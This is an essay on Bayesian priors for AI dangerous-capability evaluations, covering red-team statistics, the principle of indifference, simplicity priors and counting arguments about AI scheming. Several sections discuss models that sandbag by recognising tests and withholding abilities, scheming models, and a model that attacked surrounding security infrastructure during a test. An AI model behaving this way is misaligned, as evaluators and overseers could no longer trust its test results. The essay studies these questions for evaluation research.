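Dangerous-capability tests are often harder than this because every trial may come out the same way. Suppose a model has an unknown chance q of succeeding on each trial of some dangerous task, and that it fails all n trials. A common way to express a prior about q is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and gives each value of q a weight proportional to

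q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1).

The mean of this distribution is a/(a + b). Roughly speaking, a and b act like successes and failures that the evaluator has already counted before the test begins. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n, so by Bayes' theorem we multiply the two expressions:

q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b+n−1)

This is another Beta distribution, with b + n in place of b, so the posterior mean is a/(n + a + b). That is also the probability of success on the next trial.

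Three evaluators might use different values for a and b. Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts more weight near 0 and 1, and Beta(0.01, 1) puts nearly all its weight on very small rates. The table shows the evaluators' opinions before and after 520 failures.

| Prior | Mean before testing | Mean after 520 failures | Chance of at least one success in the next 52,000 trials |
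|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.0019 | 99% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.00096 | 90% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 0.0099 | 0.00002 | 4.5% |

For predicting the next trial, the disagreement has practically vanished, because the estimates now lie within 0.002 of each other. But it has grown in relative terms, since the highest estimate was about 50 times the lowest before the test and is now about 100 times the lowest. Further failures will not reduce this ratio, because for large n the ratio of the two means is the ratio of the two values of a, here 1 to 0.01.

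The ratio matters when very many people will use the model. The first evaluator is almost sure that the model will succeed at least once in the next 52,000 attempts, while the third thinks that unlikely. If the model fails all of those too, they will disagree just as much about the following 5.2 million.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, even though none of the three evaluators rules out anything that the others allow. The theorem guarantees only that their opinions will merge with probability 1 according to the evaluators themselves. All three are certain that the model will eventually succeed, so each gives an endless run of failures probability zero, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. But they would see an endless run of failures if the model couldn't do the task.

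All three priors give zero probability to "cannot", the hypothesis that q is exactly 0. An evaluator who takes it seriously can give it its own probability and spread the rest over the possible success rates. If she spreads it evenly, a model that can succeed has a 1/(n + 1) probability of failing all n attempts, so 520 failures multiply the odds in favour of "cannot" by 521. Someone who started at 50% for "cannot" ends at 99.8%, and someone who started at 1% ends at 84%. After 52,000 failures the second person would also be at 99.8%, so the classic reply that enough testing makes the prior irrelevant works well here.

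But it works because, under an even spread, a capable model is likely to succeed fairly often. If the evaluator instead spreads the rest according to Beta(0.01, 1), a capable model has a 93% chance of failing all 520 trials, and the odds of "cannot" rise by a factor of only 1.07. The person who started at 50% ends at 52%, and the one who started at 1% stays at about 1%. So evaluators need to agree on how likely the model is to have the ability and on how often a capable model would show it. The second is also a prior, and people often leave it unstated.

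### How many clean trials would move someone?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides when the thing tested for is rare. Red-teaming means attacking a model with hostile requests to see whether it produces harmful output. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company, but its main figures are easy to check.

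Kaur compares an elevated harm rate p with an acceptable rate that is some fraction r of it, usually half. If n trials are independent and none produces harm, the likelihood ratio of the elevated rate to the acceptable one is

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. At an elevated rate of 0.001, the chance of a clean result is 0.999^520, or 0.594. At an acceptable rate of 0.0005, it is 0.9995^520, or 0.771. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would respond to a clean result by lowering their probability of the elevated rate from 50% to about 44%.

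A clean result is much stronger evidence when the elevated rate of harm is high. By the formula, it takes 458 clean trials to shift the odds tenfold towards the acceptable rate if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, and 46,049 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur uses these figures partly to defend benchmarks, since AdvBench is big enough for a tenfold shift at the higher rate. But if at most 100,000 trials can be run, a clean result can't even double the odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

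These sample sizes are optimistic because they assume that no trial produces a harmful output. If the true rate is the acceptable one, 0.005, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in 458 trials is only about 10%. Usually at least one will appear, and the evaluator will need more trials to reach the same confidence. On average, it would take about 1,500 trials to produce a tenfold shift. For the rarer harm, the chance that an acceptable model produces no harmful outputs in 46,049 trials is also only about 10%.

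Real prompts aren't independent either. Benchmark designers often write several versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur presents this as a rough guide and acknowledges that the paper's harm rates are assumptions, since published estimates are sparse.

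### "Cannot" and "can, but rarely shows it"

Kaur's two harm rates describe how often a model misbehaves under a given test. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually ask the harder question of whether the model could do the task under *any* elicitation. Kaur argues that a null result provides almost no evidence on this question, because a model that can do the task but rarely does is nearly as likely to fail the test as one that can't.

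Kaur says that this holds whatever the number of trials, which is too strong if the capable model succeeds at a known rate. A model that succeeds in 1 trial in 10,000 on average has a 95% chance of failing 520 trials in a row but only a 1% chance of failing 46,049, so enough testing would separate it from a model that can't do the task. But the claim that a model can do the task "under some elicitation" doesn't specify a success rate. Someone who believes it can explain 46,049 failures by supposing that the rate is 1 in a million, or that the right prompts would work but nobody has tried them. More trials of the same kind can't rule out the second explanation.

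A success has a very different effect. In Kaur's comparison of the rates 0.001 and 0.0005, a single harmful output in 520 trials shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.54. But if the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, and an incapable model would have a 1% chance of seeming to produce it, then a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100.

An evaluator can make failures more informative by using a better test, and Kaur explains how to measure whether she has one. Let q₁ be the chance that the test brings out a success if the hypothesis of danger is true, and q₀ the chance if it is false. After n independent failures, the likelihood ratio of danger to safety is

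[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed attack moves the odds ninefold towards safety. A fixed set of prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean trials to do the same. How far a failed attack moves the odds depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀. With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.85, five failed attacks move the odds by a factor of only 7.6, less than one does in the first test. A high rate of successful attacks therefore doesn't prove that a test is good, since the attacks may succeed nearly as often against safe models.

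To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. She runs the same test on it and sees how often it succeeds. This is the best available way to check whether the prompts were poor. In the earlier example of 20 failures, the evaluator had to guess that a capable model would succeed in 5% of attempts under poor elicitation. If a control model succeeds in 90% of attempts with the same prompts and tools, she has some grounds for expecting far more than 5% from a capable new model. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost no laboratories publish the success rate.

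However, she has to assume that the new model would respond to the test as the control did. If the new model recognises the test and holds back, q₁ as measured on the control is too high and the failures are weaker evidence than the formula suggests. The control can rule out a broken server or hopeless prompts, but ruling out sandbagging takes a control that is itself inclined to sandbag, or some other kind of evidence. She also has to check that the trials are independent. As Kaur points out, an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each guided by the one before, has run only one trial.

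### Catastrophes that have not happened

The online essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues more generally that priors do not converge for events such as an AI killing everyone. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give it roughly the same value given the evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid striking the Earth is canonical, even though nobody has watched such an impact, because astronomers keep collecting orbital data that bear directly on it. The essay argues that AI catastrophe is different because another year without a disaster fits a framework in which disaster is coming about as well as one in which it isn't. The likelihood ratio therefore stays near 1, and the priors barely change.

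The essay uses a model to show that averaging over many hypotheses can leave people's estimates far apart. This answers the objection that sensible people average in this way, so their estimates should be less extreme than any one framework's. In the model, each framework is like a programming language, and each extra bit of code needed to write down a hypothesis halves its prior. Suppose one group of hypotheses puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and another puts it at 5%. If the first group is 10 bits shorter than the second in one language and 10 bits longer in another, a person using the first language favours it by about 1,000 to 1, and a person using the other disfavours it by as much. Their averages are therefore still about 90% and 5%.

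New evidence may even move people's estimates further apart. The essay describes a hypothetical model that finds many unknown security flaws. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it and raises their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Another expects the shock to lead to regulation in time to prevent a catastrophe, and lowers their estimate.

The argument is sound if the evidence is almost neutral between the two groups of hypotheses, as the theorem about averages assumes, but whether it is neutral is an empirical question. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 10% chance every year and another gives it 0.1%. Five quiet years are about 0.59 times as likely on the first view as on the second, and 22 quiet years are about 0.1 times as likely. The essay's claim that a thousand quiet years would change nothing is therefore wrong about these two people,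 though it is right about someone who expects disaster only after AI passes a certain level of ability, because that person expected the quiet years too.

Capability claims are in a better position because people can test them in advance. An evaluator can let a model attack the same test server 500 times, but nobody can rerun this century to see how often it ends badly. The essay notes that existential catastrophe is commonly defined as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and that no finite stretch of history could establish that a loss is permanent. By contrast, a single successful run can establish that a model can break into a server, if the evaluator rules out luck and cheating.

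The essay's remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on a precursor, an observable event that has to come before the catastrophe, and on how seeing it should change their estimates. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of computing resources illicitly and without human help. Results from some dangerous-capability tests could also serve as precursors.

Even so, the argument applies in part to capability claims. The people who drew opposite conclusions from the security flaws agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about what would follow, so no capability test would have settled their dispute. And when a model keeps failing a task, it may be unable to do the task, or able but withholding the ability. Like the essay's two frameworks, both explanations predict what everyone has seen.

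### From one model to its successor

All the calculations so far assume that the trials test one model under the conditions that matter. But developers keep replacing their models, so part of the evidence goes out of date before it can accumulate.

We can see how much this matters by returning to two of the Beta priors. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a new model has the same success rate as its predecessor, which failed 520 trials, and a 10% chance that the old results tell her nothing, so that she has to fall back on her original prior. With Beta(1, 1), her estimate for the new model is

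0.9 × 0.0019 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.052.

With Beta(0.01, 1), the estimate is about 0.001. The higher estimate is still about 50 times the lower one, as it was before any testing. More trials of the old model would hardly help, because the higher estimate can't fall below 0.05 however many failures she adds. Testing the new model would help, as would a good reason to think that the chance of a break with the past is much smaller than 10%.

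Experience suggests that the chance is not small. Anyone who had expected GPT-6.2 Astra to repeat GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network would have been badly wrong, because Astra broke in every time. Successes probably carry over to later models better than failures do, since developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last. Tendencies are harder to predict from an earlier model, whether or not that model showed them. In OpenAI's test, Sol often attacked the surrounding security infrastructure, while GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.2, never did.

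Even for a single model, applying test results to real use requires an assumption. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that split a dangerous task into ordered steps and start the model from a prepared position at each one. The results apply to a deployed model only under what the paper calls the transport assumption, which is that the chance of success at each step in real use is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before that step. The paper states that the test doesn't check this assumption.

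Calculations by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that what test results can certify depends heavily on the conditions of use. Suppose a task has four steps and the model fails all ten trials at each. These results are enough to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but in only up to 10 if it keeps its progress after a failure.

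They also give an example of how success rates measured one step at a time can mislead. The task has two steps, and a hidden condition, fixed at the start of each campaign, determines whether the model will succeed at both or fail at both. If the condition allows success in 10% of campaigns, a tester who starts a fresh campaign for each trial will measure a 10% success rate at each step. If she assumes the steps are independent, she will calculate a 1% chance of completing both in two attempts, when the actual chance is 10%.

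Kaur makes a similar point about ordinary benchmarks. A clean result on one set of requests puts no upper limit on the harm rate for another set unless something connects the two. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, and attackers may well write requests that look more like the benchmark prompts.

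The transport assumption is even less plausible for a successor, because a more capable model will tend to exceed its predecessor's success rates. Some knowledge does carry over, mostly about the tests. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra can now serve as a positive control for the institute's network. The institute could also count how often, in earlier pairs of models, the successor managed something its predecessor never had. This would provide a factual basis for the 10% in the calculation above, though the institute would have to decide which pairs were similar enough to include.

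## Can reason alone fix the right prior?

Testing can't always correct a bad prior, so it would help to know which priors are rational. Objective Bayesians think we can work this out by reason alone. They accept the laws of probability and conditionalization, and add that rationality puts further limits on the ur-prior. On the strongest version of their view, only one ur-prior is rational, so two evaluators with the same total evidence cannot both be rational if one gives sandbagging a probability of 5% and the other gives it 30%.

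Subjective Bayesians reply that any coherent ur-prior will do. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor challenges this with the example of Ira, who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese and fits his other opinions around that. Ira's opinions obey the laws of probability, but no evidence logically consistent with a cheese moon can change his mind. Forbidding certainty about anything that could be false would not help much, since Ira could comply by lowering his confidence to 99%. To exclude priors like his, objective Bayesians need a rule that assigns specific prior probabilities.

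### Equal reasons, equal probabilities

The oldest such rule is the principle of indifference, which gives hypotheses equal probability when nothing favours one over another. If there are goats behind two of three doors and we know nothing else, the chance of a goat behind any particular door is 2/3.

Huemer argues for the principle in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. Suppose that the probability of a claim measures how much reason someone has to believe it. If she had more reason to believe A than B, she would have a reason to prefer A. So if she has no reason to prefer either, she has equal reason to believe each, and their probabilities are equal. The argument assumes that reasons come in amounts, but not that she has any evidence. Someone with no reason to believe either claim still has equal reason to believe each, which is why the principle seems able to derive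 probabilities from ignorance.

### One state of ignorance, several numbers

Unfortunately, the probability depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose all we know about a new model is that its time horizon is between 1 and 100 hours, and we want the probability that it is above 10 hours. If every hour in the range gets equal weight, the answer is 90/99, or about 91%. But people who study time horizons usually think in doublings, and on that logarithmic scale the step from 1 to 10 hours is as big as the step from 10 to 100. If we give equal weight to equal distances on that scale, the answer is 50%.

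The probability also depends on how the possibilities are listed. An evaluator who knows nothing about whether a model can write working malware might list "can" and "cannot" and give each 1/2. A colleague might sort the possibilities by the least help the model would need: it cannot do it at all, it can when prompted, it can with tools, or it can after fine-tuning (further training on the task). Equal weight on these four makes the probability of "can" 3/4. A third evaluator could keep "can" as one item and split "cannot" into three kinds of failure, and equal weight would then make the probability of "can" 1/4.

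Some descriptions are plainly worse than others. In one of Huemer's examples, a stranger has a playing card in his pocket, and we ask how likely it is to be the four of clubs. The natural answer is 1/52. We could also get 1/6 by dividing the possibilities into "a three", "a four" and "something else", then dividing the fours into clubs and non-clubs, but nobody finds this division natural. Hours and doublings, however, both seem natural, so we can't choose between them by asking which description is natural.

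Two older puzzles have the same form. The first, Bertrand's paradox, asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post, works through three standard answers:

- If we choose two random points on the circumference and join them, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord at right angles there, the probability is 1/2.
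- If we choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, the probability is 1/4.

The second puzzle is Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which Eagle discusses. A factory makes metal cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, and we want the probability that a cube has an edge of at least 2 cm. Treating all edge lengths as equally likely gives 1/2. The same cubes have faces between 1 and 9 cm², and treating all face areas as equally likely gives 5/8. Their volumes are between 1 and 27 cm³, and treating all volumes as equally likely gives 19/26, or about 73%. A cube's edge length determines its face area and volume, so all three calculations start from the same information.

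### Invariance

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought people had applied indifference to the wrong things. He proposed that we should be indifferent between equivalent versions of a *problem* and choose a prior that gives the same answer to all of them. Bertrand's puzzle doesn't specify the circle's exact position or size, so the answer shouldn't change if we shift the circle a little or resize it. Jaynes showed that only the second method meets this requirement, which makes the answer 1/2.

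For the cube factory, Eagle describes a solution in which the weight of an interval from x to y is log y − log x. The probability of an edge of at least 2 cm is then

(log 3 − log 2) / (log 3 − log 1) ≈ 0.37.

Areas and volumes give the same result, because the logarithm of an area is twice the logarithm of the edge, the logarithm of a volume is three times that of the edge, and these factors cancel. The method gives 50% for the time horizon.

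The method favors the logarithmic scale only if we assume a particular symmetry. Changing units isn't enough. If we convert 1 to 100 hours into 60 to 6,000 minutes and spread the probability evenly over minutes, the chance of more than 10 hours is still 91%. To get 50%, we have to assume that multiplying a horizon by ten takes us equally far wherever we start. This may be a good assumption, but it is a claim about AI models. Eagle makes the general point that we need substantive knowledge to say which changes leave a problem essentially the same, so the resulting prior doesn't express pure ignorance.

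The answer also depends on the limits of the range, which invariance does not determine. The logarithmic prior gives "above 10 hours" a probability of 67% if the model's horizon could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 hours, but 25% if it could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100 hours. We can't avoid choosing a lower limit by starting the range at zero, because the logarithmic scale has infinite length below any positive number, so the probabilities couldn't add up to one.

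### Maximum entropy

Evaluators usually know something, and Jaynes had a second rule for such cases. Among all the probability assignments that fit the known constraints, it selects the one with the greatest entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possibilities. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal and falls to zero when one possibility is certain. The idea is that choosing the maximum adds as little information as possible to what the constraints already contain. With no constraints the rule reduces to indifference.

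Suppose an evaluator considers horizons of 1, 10 and 100 hours. Equal probabilities would make the average 37 hours, but earlier evidence has convinced her that it should be 20. Many probability assignments have that average, and the one with the greatest entropy gives 44% to 1 hour, 40% to 10 hours and 16% to 100 hours.

The rule uses her evidence, but the probabilities it gives still depend on which levels she lists. If she adds a 30-hour level and keeps the average at 20 hours, the four probabilities become 35%, 31%, 24% and 9%. The chance of a horizon above 10 hours rises from 16% to 33%, even though she has learned nothing new about the model.

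Eagle has two further objections. When the constraints rule out equal probabilities, there may not be a single assignment with the greatest entropy. Even when there is one, it commits whoever adopts it to a precise policy on how fast to learn from new evidence, though it may look neutral between hypotheses. Some people form a firm opinion after a few results while others wait for many more, and Eagle thinks some of this variation is reasonable.

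### Spreading probability over what explains the rest

Huemer keeps the principle of indifference but limits where we may apply it. Under his Explanatory Priority Proviso, if one variable explains another, we should spread probability evenly over the first and calculate the probabilities of the second from it.

In Huemer's simplest example, somebody draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. If we start with the lamp, "on" and "off" get 1/2 each, so the probability of a red marble is 1/2. If we start with the marble, each colour gets 1/3, so the probability that the lamp is on is 1/3. Nearly everyone will prefer the second calculation, and Huemer's explanation is that the draw determines the state of the lamp. He counts causes as more basic than their effects, earlier events as more basic than later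 ones, and parts as more basic than wholes.

The proviso also settles some harder cases. Sue has driven 100 miles, taking between one and two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. The probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we give equal weight to times, but 2/3 if we give equal weight to speeds. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed caused the trip to take as long as it did.

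Under the proviso, equal weight should go on whatever explains the time horizon, because a horizon is a summary of how a model performs and something more basic must explain it. Suppose that the model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of task. It then has a 50% chance of finishing a task whose length in hours is 0.69 divided by that rate, so horizons from 1 to 100 hours correspond to rates from 0.69 down to 0.0069 mistakes per hour. With equal weight on these rates, the probability of a horizon above 10 hours is only 9%. But the mistake rate has causes of its own, such as the amount of training. If each extra unit of training doubles the horizon, equal weight on amounts of training makes the probability 50% again.

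The proviso helps, because both stories count against 91%. But we can't use it to choose between 9% and 50% until we know which story is true and whether there is a deeper one. Huemer recognises this difficulty. He advises using the most basic level we know of and revising the prior if we discover a more basic one. Where people dispute what the basic level is, he suggests that we may be able to spread probability evenly over the competing theories first. With these two theories, that would give about 30%, but we would also have to decide how to list the theories.

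Applying indifference to a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, doesn't help either, even though they are more basic than anything the model does. If we gave equal weight to every possible setting of the parameters, we would be almost certain that the model could do nothing, because nearly all settings produce gibberish. This is a mistake because we know that training selected the parameters. Indifference was only meant for people with no relevant evidence, and everyone who evaluates a frontier model has some.

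### Indifference can prevent learning

Equal weights can also make evidence useless. In an example adapted from Eagle, a model attempts a task nine times, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. An evaluator with no information might give the 512 possible sequences of results equal probability. If the model then fails eight times, two sequences remain, one ending in failure and one in success, and they are still equally probable. Her probability that the ninth attempt fails is therefore 1/2, as it was at the start. In a longer series, it would be 1/2 even after eight thousand failures.

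Such an evaluator reasons as if she knew that each attempt was the toss of a fair coin. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap divided the probability differently. His method gives equal weight to each possible number of failures in nine attempts, from zero to nine, and then divides that weight equally among the sequences with that number of failures. Nine failures in a row get a probability of 1/10. Eight failures followed by a success get only 1/90, because nine different sequences contain exactly one success. After eight failures, the odds are therefore 9 to 1 that the ninth attempt will fail.

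Both methods apply the principle of indifference, so Carnap's needs some further defence. Huemer defends it by appealing to explanatory priority. The model has some chance of success on each attempt, and this chance explains the sequence of results. If we spread probability evenly over the possible chances, we get the same 9:1. This even spread is the Beta(1, 1) prior from the calculation with 520 failures, so Huemer's argument supports that prior too.

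The argument depends on a view about the laws of nature. If laws and chances govern events, they are more basic than the events. But some philosophers, following David Hume, think that laws merely summarise what happens. On their view the individual events are more basic, so under the proviso we should weight the sequences equally, and we would then learn nothing from experience. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject the Humean view. The dispute seems to matter less for an AI model, because its parameters exist before the test and help to explain every result.

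The Beta(1, 1) prior still assigns zero probability to "cannot", so Huemer considers one that assigns 1/4 to "always", 1/4 to "never" and 1/2 to the rates in between. After 97 failures, "never" has a probability of 98%. But after a single failure, the probability that the next attempt will fail is already 5/6, which Huemer himself finds hard to believe. He suggests corrections, such as adding the possibility that no law governs the outcome, but each involves another choice. Applying indifference leads to three different probabilities that the next attempt will fail after one failure: 1/2 from the sequences, 2/3 from the chances, and 5/6 from the chances with "always" and "never" added.

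Beddor thinks the threat to learning is more fundamental than the puzzles about cubes and chords, because before we have any evidence, nothing favours a world where the past is a good guide to the future over one where it isn't. He tries to justify priors by their reliability instead of by reason alone.

### Simplicity priors

Another approach favours simple hypotheses instead of treating all hypotheses equally. Its best-known version comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s asked how to predict the next item in a sequence. Eagle introduces it with a case that Carnap's method gets wrong. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has five 0s and four 1s, so the method slightly favours another 0, but anyone who sees the pattern will predict a 1.

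Solomonoff's prior takes account of patterns by treating each sequence as the output of a computer program. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^(−n), and the probability of a sequence σ is the total weight of all the programs that produce it:

P(σ) = Σ 2^(−length of program) ≈ 2^(−C(σ)),

where C(σ) is the length of the shortest program that produces σ. A million digits of alternating 0s and 1s come from a very short program. A million digits with no pattern need a program about as long as the sequence itself. The prior therefore strongly favours orderly sequences, and it can learn any computable pattern, because each one has some program and so some weight.

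This still relies partly on indifference, because the weight 2^(−n) is the chance of writing a particular n-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Solomonoff in effect applies equal weights to the text of the programs instead of to the results they could produce.

Programs need a language, and the length of the shortest program depends on which one we use. The standard reassurance is a theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant k such that

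C₁(σ) ≤ C₂(σ) + k

for every sequence σ. To see why, suppose we write, in the first language, a translator for the second. We can then run any program from the second language by putting the translator in front of it, which adds only the length of the translator. This length is k, and it stays the same however long the sequence becomes. For a sequence of a billion digits, a translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters.

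The choice of language matters a great deal for a short sequence. A difference of k bits in length changes the probability by a factor of 2^k, which is about 10^30 when k is only 100. Twenty passes and failures amount to 20 bits of data. A longer record won't help us choose between "cannot" and "can, but withholds in every test" either. Whichever is shorter in our chosen language will keep its advantage as long as we keep testing in the same way.

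We would probably expect "the model cannot do this" to be shorter than "the model can do this but behaves differently in tests", since the second hypothesis has to include both the ability and some way of recognising a test. But somebody could design a language in which "behaves differently in tests" is a single symbol, just as Goodman could treat "grue" as a basic colour word. Rejecting this language as artificial and insisting on the simplest one would not solve the problem, because we would need a language in which to measure the simplicity of languages.

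Solomonoff's strongest argument for his prior was that it discovers any describable regularity from a relatively small sample. Eagle reports a reply from Tom Sterkenburg, who points out that the proof assumes the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. This amounts to assuming that nature works by the kind of rule the prior was built to find, so its success is not so surprising. Also, no program can calculate C(σ) for every sequence, so people who appeal to simplicity in real cases have to rely on an approximation or on their own sense of what is simple.

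### Counting the ways a model could scheme

AI researchers have long argued about indifference and simplicity in connection with scheming. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims and behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own aims later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* sets out what he calls the counting argument for expecting such models. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to score well now. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

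Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that has learned addition must give specific answers to sums it has never seen, while one that has memorised its training examples may answer them in any way. By this reasoning, there are "more" memorisers, so we should expect training to produce one. To show how strong this looks on paper, they take a network trained on 992 sums out of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers with up to four digits. The number of ways to fill in the other answers has about 430 million digits, and practically all of them are badly wrong, yet trained networks do learn to add.

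Belrose and Pope also rule out the explanation that networks can't represent the bad solutions. They cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These bad networks were close to good ones in the space of possible parameters. In one experiment, ordinary training passed among the bad networks and reached a good one, which was right on 98.5% of new examples, where guessing would score 50%. So training doesn't work like a random draw from all the networks that fit the training examples.

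Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference. They don't accept Huemer's proviso, and they argue that it wouldn't save the argument about scheming anyway. The proviso would allow us to count goals only if a model's goal were a separate component that explained its behaviour. They think that talk of a model's goals just summarises its behaviour, so the behaviour is more basic. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1% or less.

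In the discussion below their essay, one commenter argued that they should have counted parameter settings, because training adjusts parameters and a simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one. If we count settings, we should expect networks to learn addition. We may still expect schemers, since "any goal whatever" takes less specifying than "this particular goal". Another participant asked what the counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%.

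The commenters also disagreed about what the success of ordinary training shows. In a study by Langosco and colleagues, an AI was trained on a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge. It learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to correct this. Training found the intended rule even though a vast number of stranger rules would also have fitted those games. The reply was that this simple AI was incapable of scheming, and that for an AI capable of it, *every* goal fits the training, because it would behave well whatever its goal. I think this is the more important point, because a schemer would also get good results on new examples, so such results can't refute the original in the way they refute the parody.

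Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument, which he calls "hazy". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so unless we have some reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope answer with a hazy version of the parody, which would also have misled us. This shows that such guesses can be badly wrong, but rejecting indifference only removes one reason for a high probability of scheming, without providing a reason for a low one. Their 0.1% therefore has to rest on evidence about what training favours. For example, they mention that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with scheming. They give this evidence only briefly, and it seems too weak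 to support such a small number.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a position between the two sides. It compares the space of possible goals to a flat map of the Earth, where a country's apparent size depends on the projection. A commenter objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of the space on almost any projection. The author replied that this counts projections instead of goals, and noted that evolution produces legs easily even though hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train models.

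This dispute about motives affects estimates of capability because a model might sandbag, or deliberately fail a test. If only a schemer would do this, the probability of "can, but withholds" cannot be higher than the probability of scheming. An evaluator who gives "cannot" 80% and accepts Belrose and Pope's figure must favour "cannot" over "can, but withholds" by at least 800:1, compared with the trusting evaluator's 16:1. However, a model might withhold an ability without being a schemer, for instance because someone trained it to fail that test. An evaluator convinced that scheming is rare would still need to estimate the probability of withholding for other reasons.

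## Can a prior be justified if other priors are also allowed?

Attempts to find the one correct prior by reason alone require choices that reason doesn't settle, such as how to divide up the possibilities. Many philosophers think a prior can still be legitimate, but they disagree about what makes it so.

Suppose two panels of experts have the same test results and background information about a new model. One panel assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that the model has a dangerous ability and withholds it in tests. The other assigns 30%. Both obey the laws of probability, and neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning.

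### Coherence as the only requirement

Subjective Bayesians such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage treat a probability as somebody's opinion and allow any coherent ur-prior. Savage admitted, in a passage that Stewart and Sterkenburg quote, that this theory doesn't guarantee agreement, even among honest people who communicate freely. This didn't distress him, because he thought some disagreements involve no dishonesty, bad reasoning or failure to communicate. He would presumably have allowed both panels' probabilities.

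But a panel at 99.9% could also keep its prior, and so could Beddor's Ira, who is certain that the moon is made of cheese. In another version of the example, Ira becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green the more green ones he sees, and he is still coherent. Each time a model failed to break into a server, an evaluator with a similar prior could become more confident that the model can do it.

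In *Why Subjectivism?*, the philosopher de Canson says she knows of no contemporary published defence of the claim that rationality requires only respect for logic and one's own evidence. She thinks even the famous subjectivists rejected it. Frank Ramsey wanted opinions to be consistent with the facts as well as with each other. De Finetti recommended evaluating people's probabilities, for example by how competently and carefully they forecast.

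De Canson nevertheless tries to show the appeal of the unpopular claim. She argues that its critics assume a *telic* account of rationality (from the Greek for an end or aim), on which an opinion is rational if it relates in the right way to the aim of inquiry, such as accuracy or successful action. The argument that incoherent people are sure to lose money is telic because it rests on the consequences of their opinions. On the alternative account, which she calls *poric* (from the Greek for the means to an end), an opinion is rational if the person's means of inquiry warrant it.

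The two accounts may recommend the same opinion for different reasons. If someone has seen a coin land heads, she should be certain that it did. A telic philosopher might say this is because any other opinion would cost her money, while a poric philosopher might say it is because she saw it happen.

De Canson sets out the poric argument for subjectivism most fully in her thesis, *Beliefs About the Unobserved* (2020). She supposes that people reason and observe perfectly but have no other means of inquiry. They would then know everything that can be known without evidence and everything they have observed, but she argues that neither reason nor observation warrants any particular probability for claims about the unobserved. On the poric account, there is therefore nothing in particular that people ought to think about the unobserved, and real people can't do better because they reason and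 observe imperfectly.

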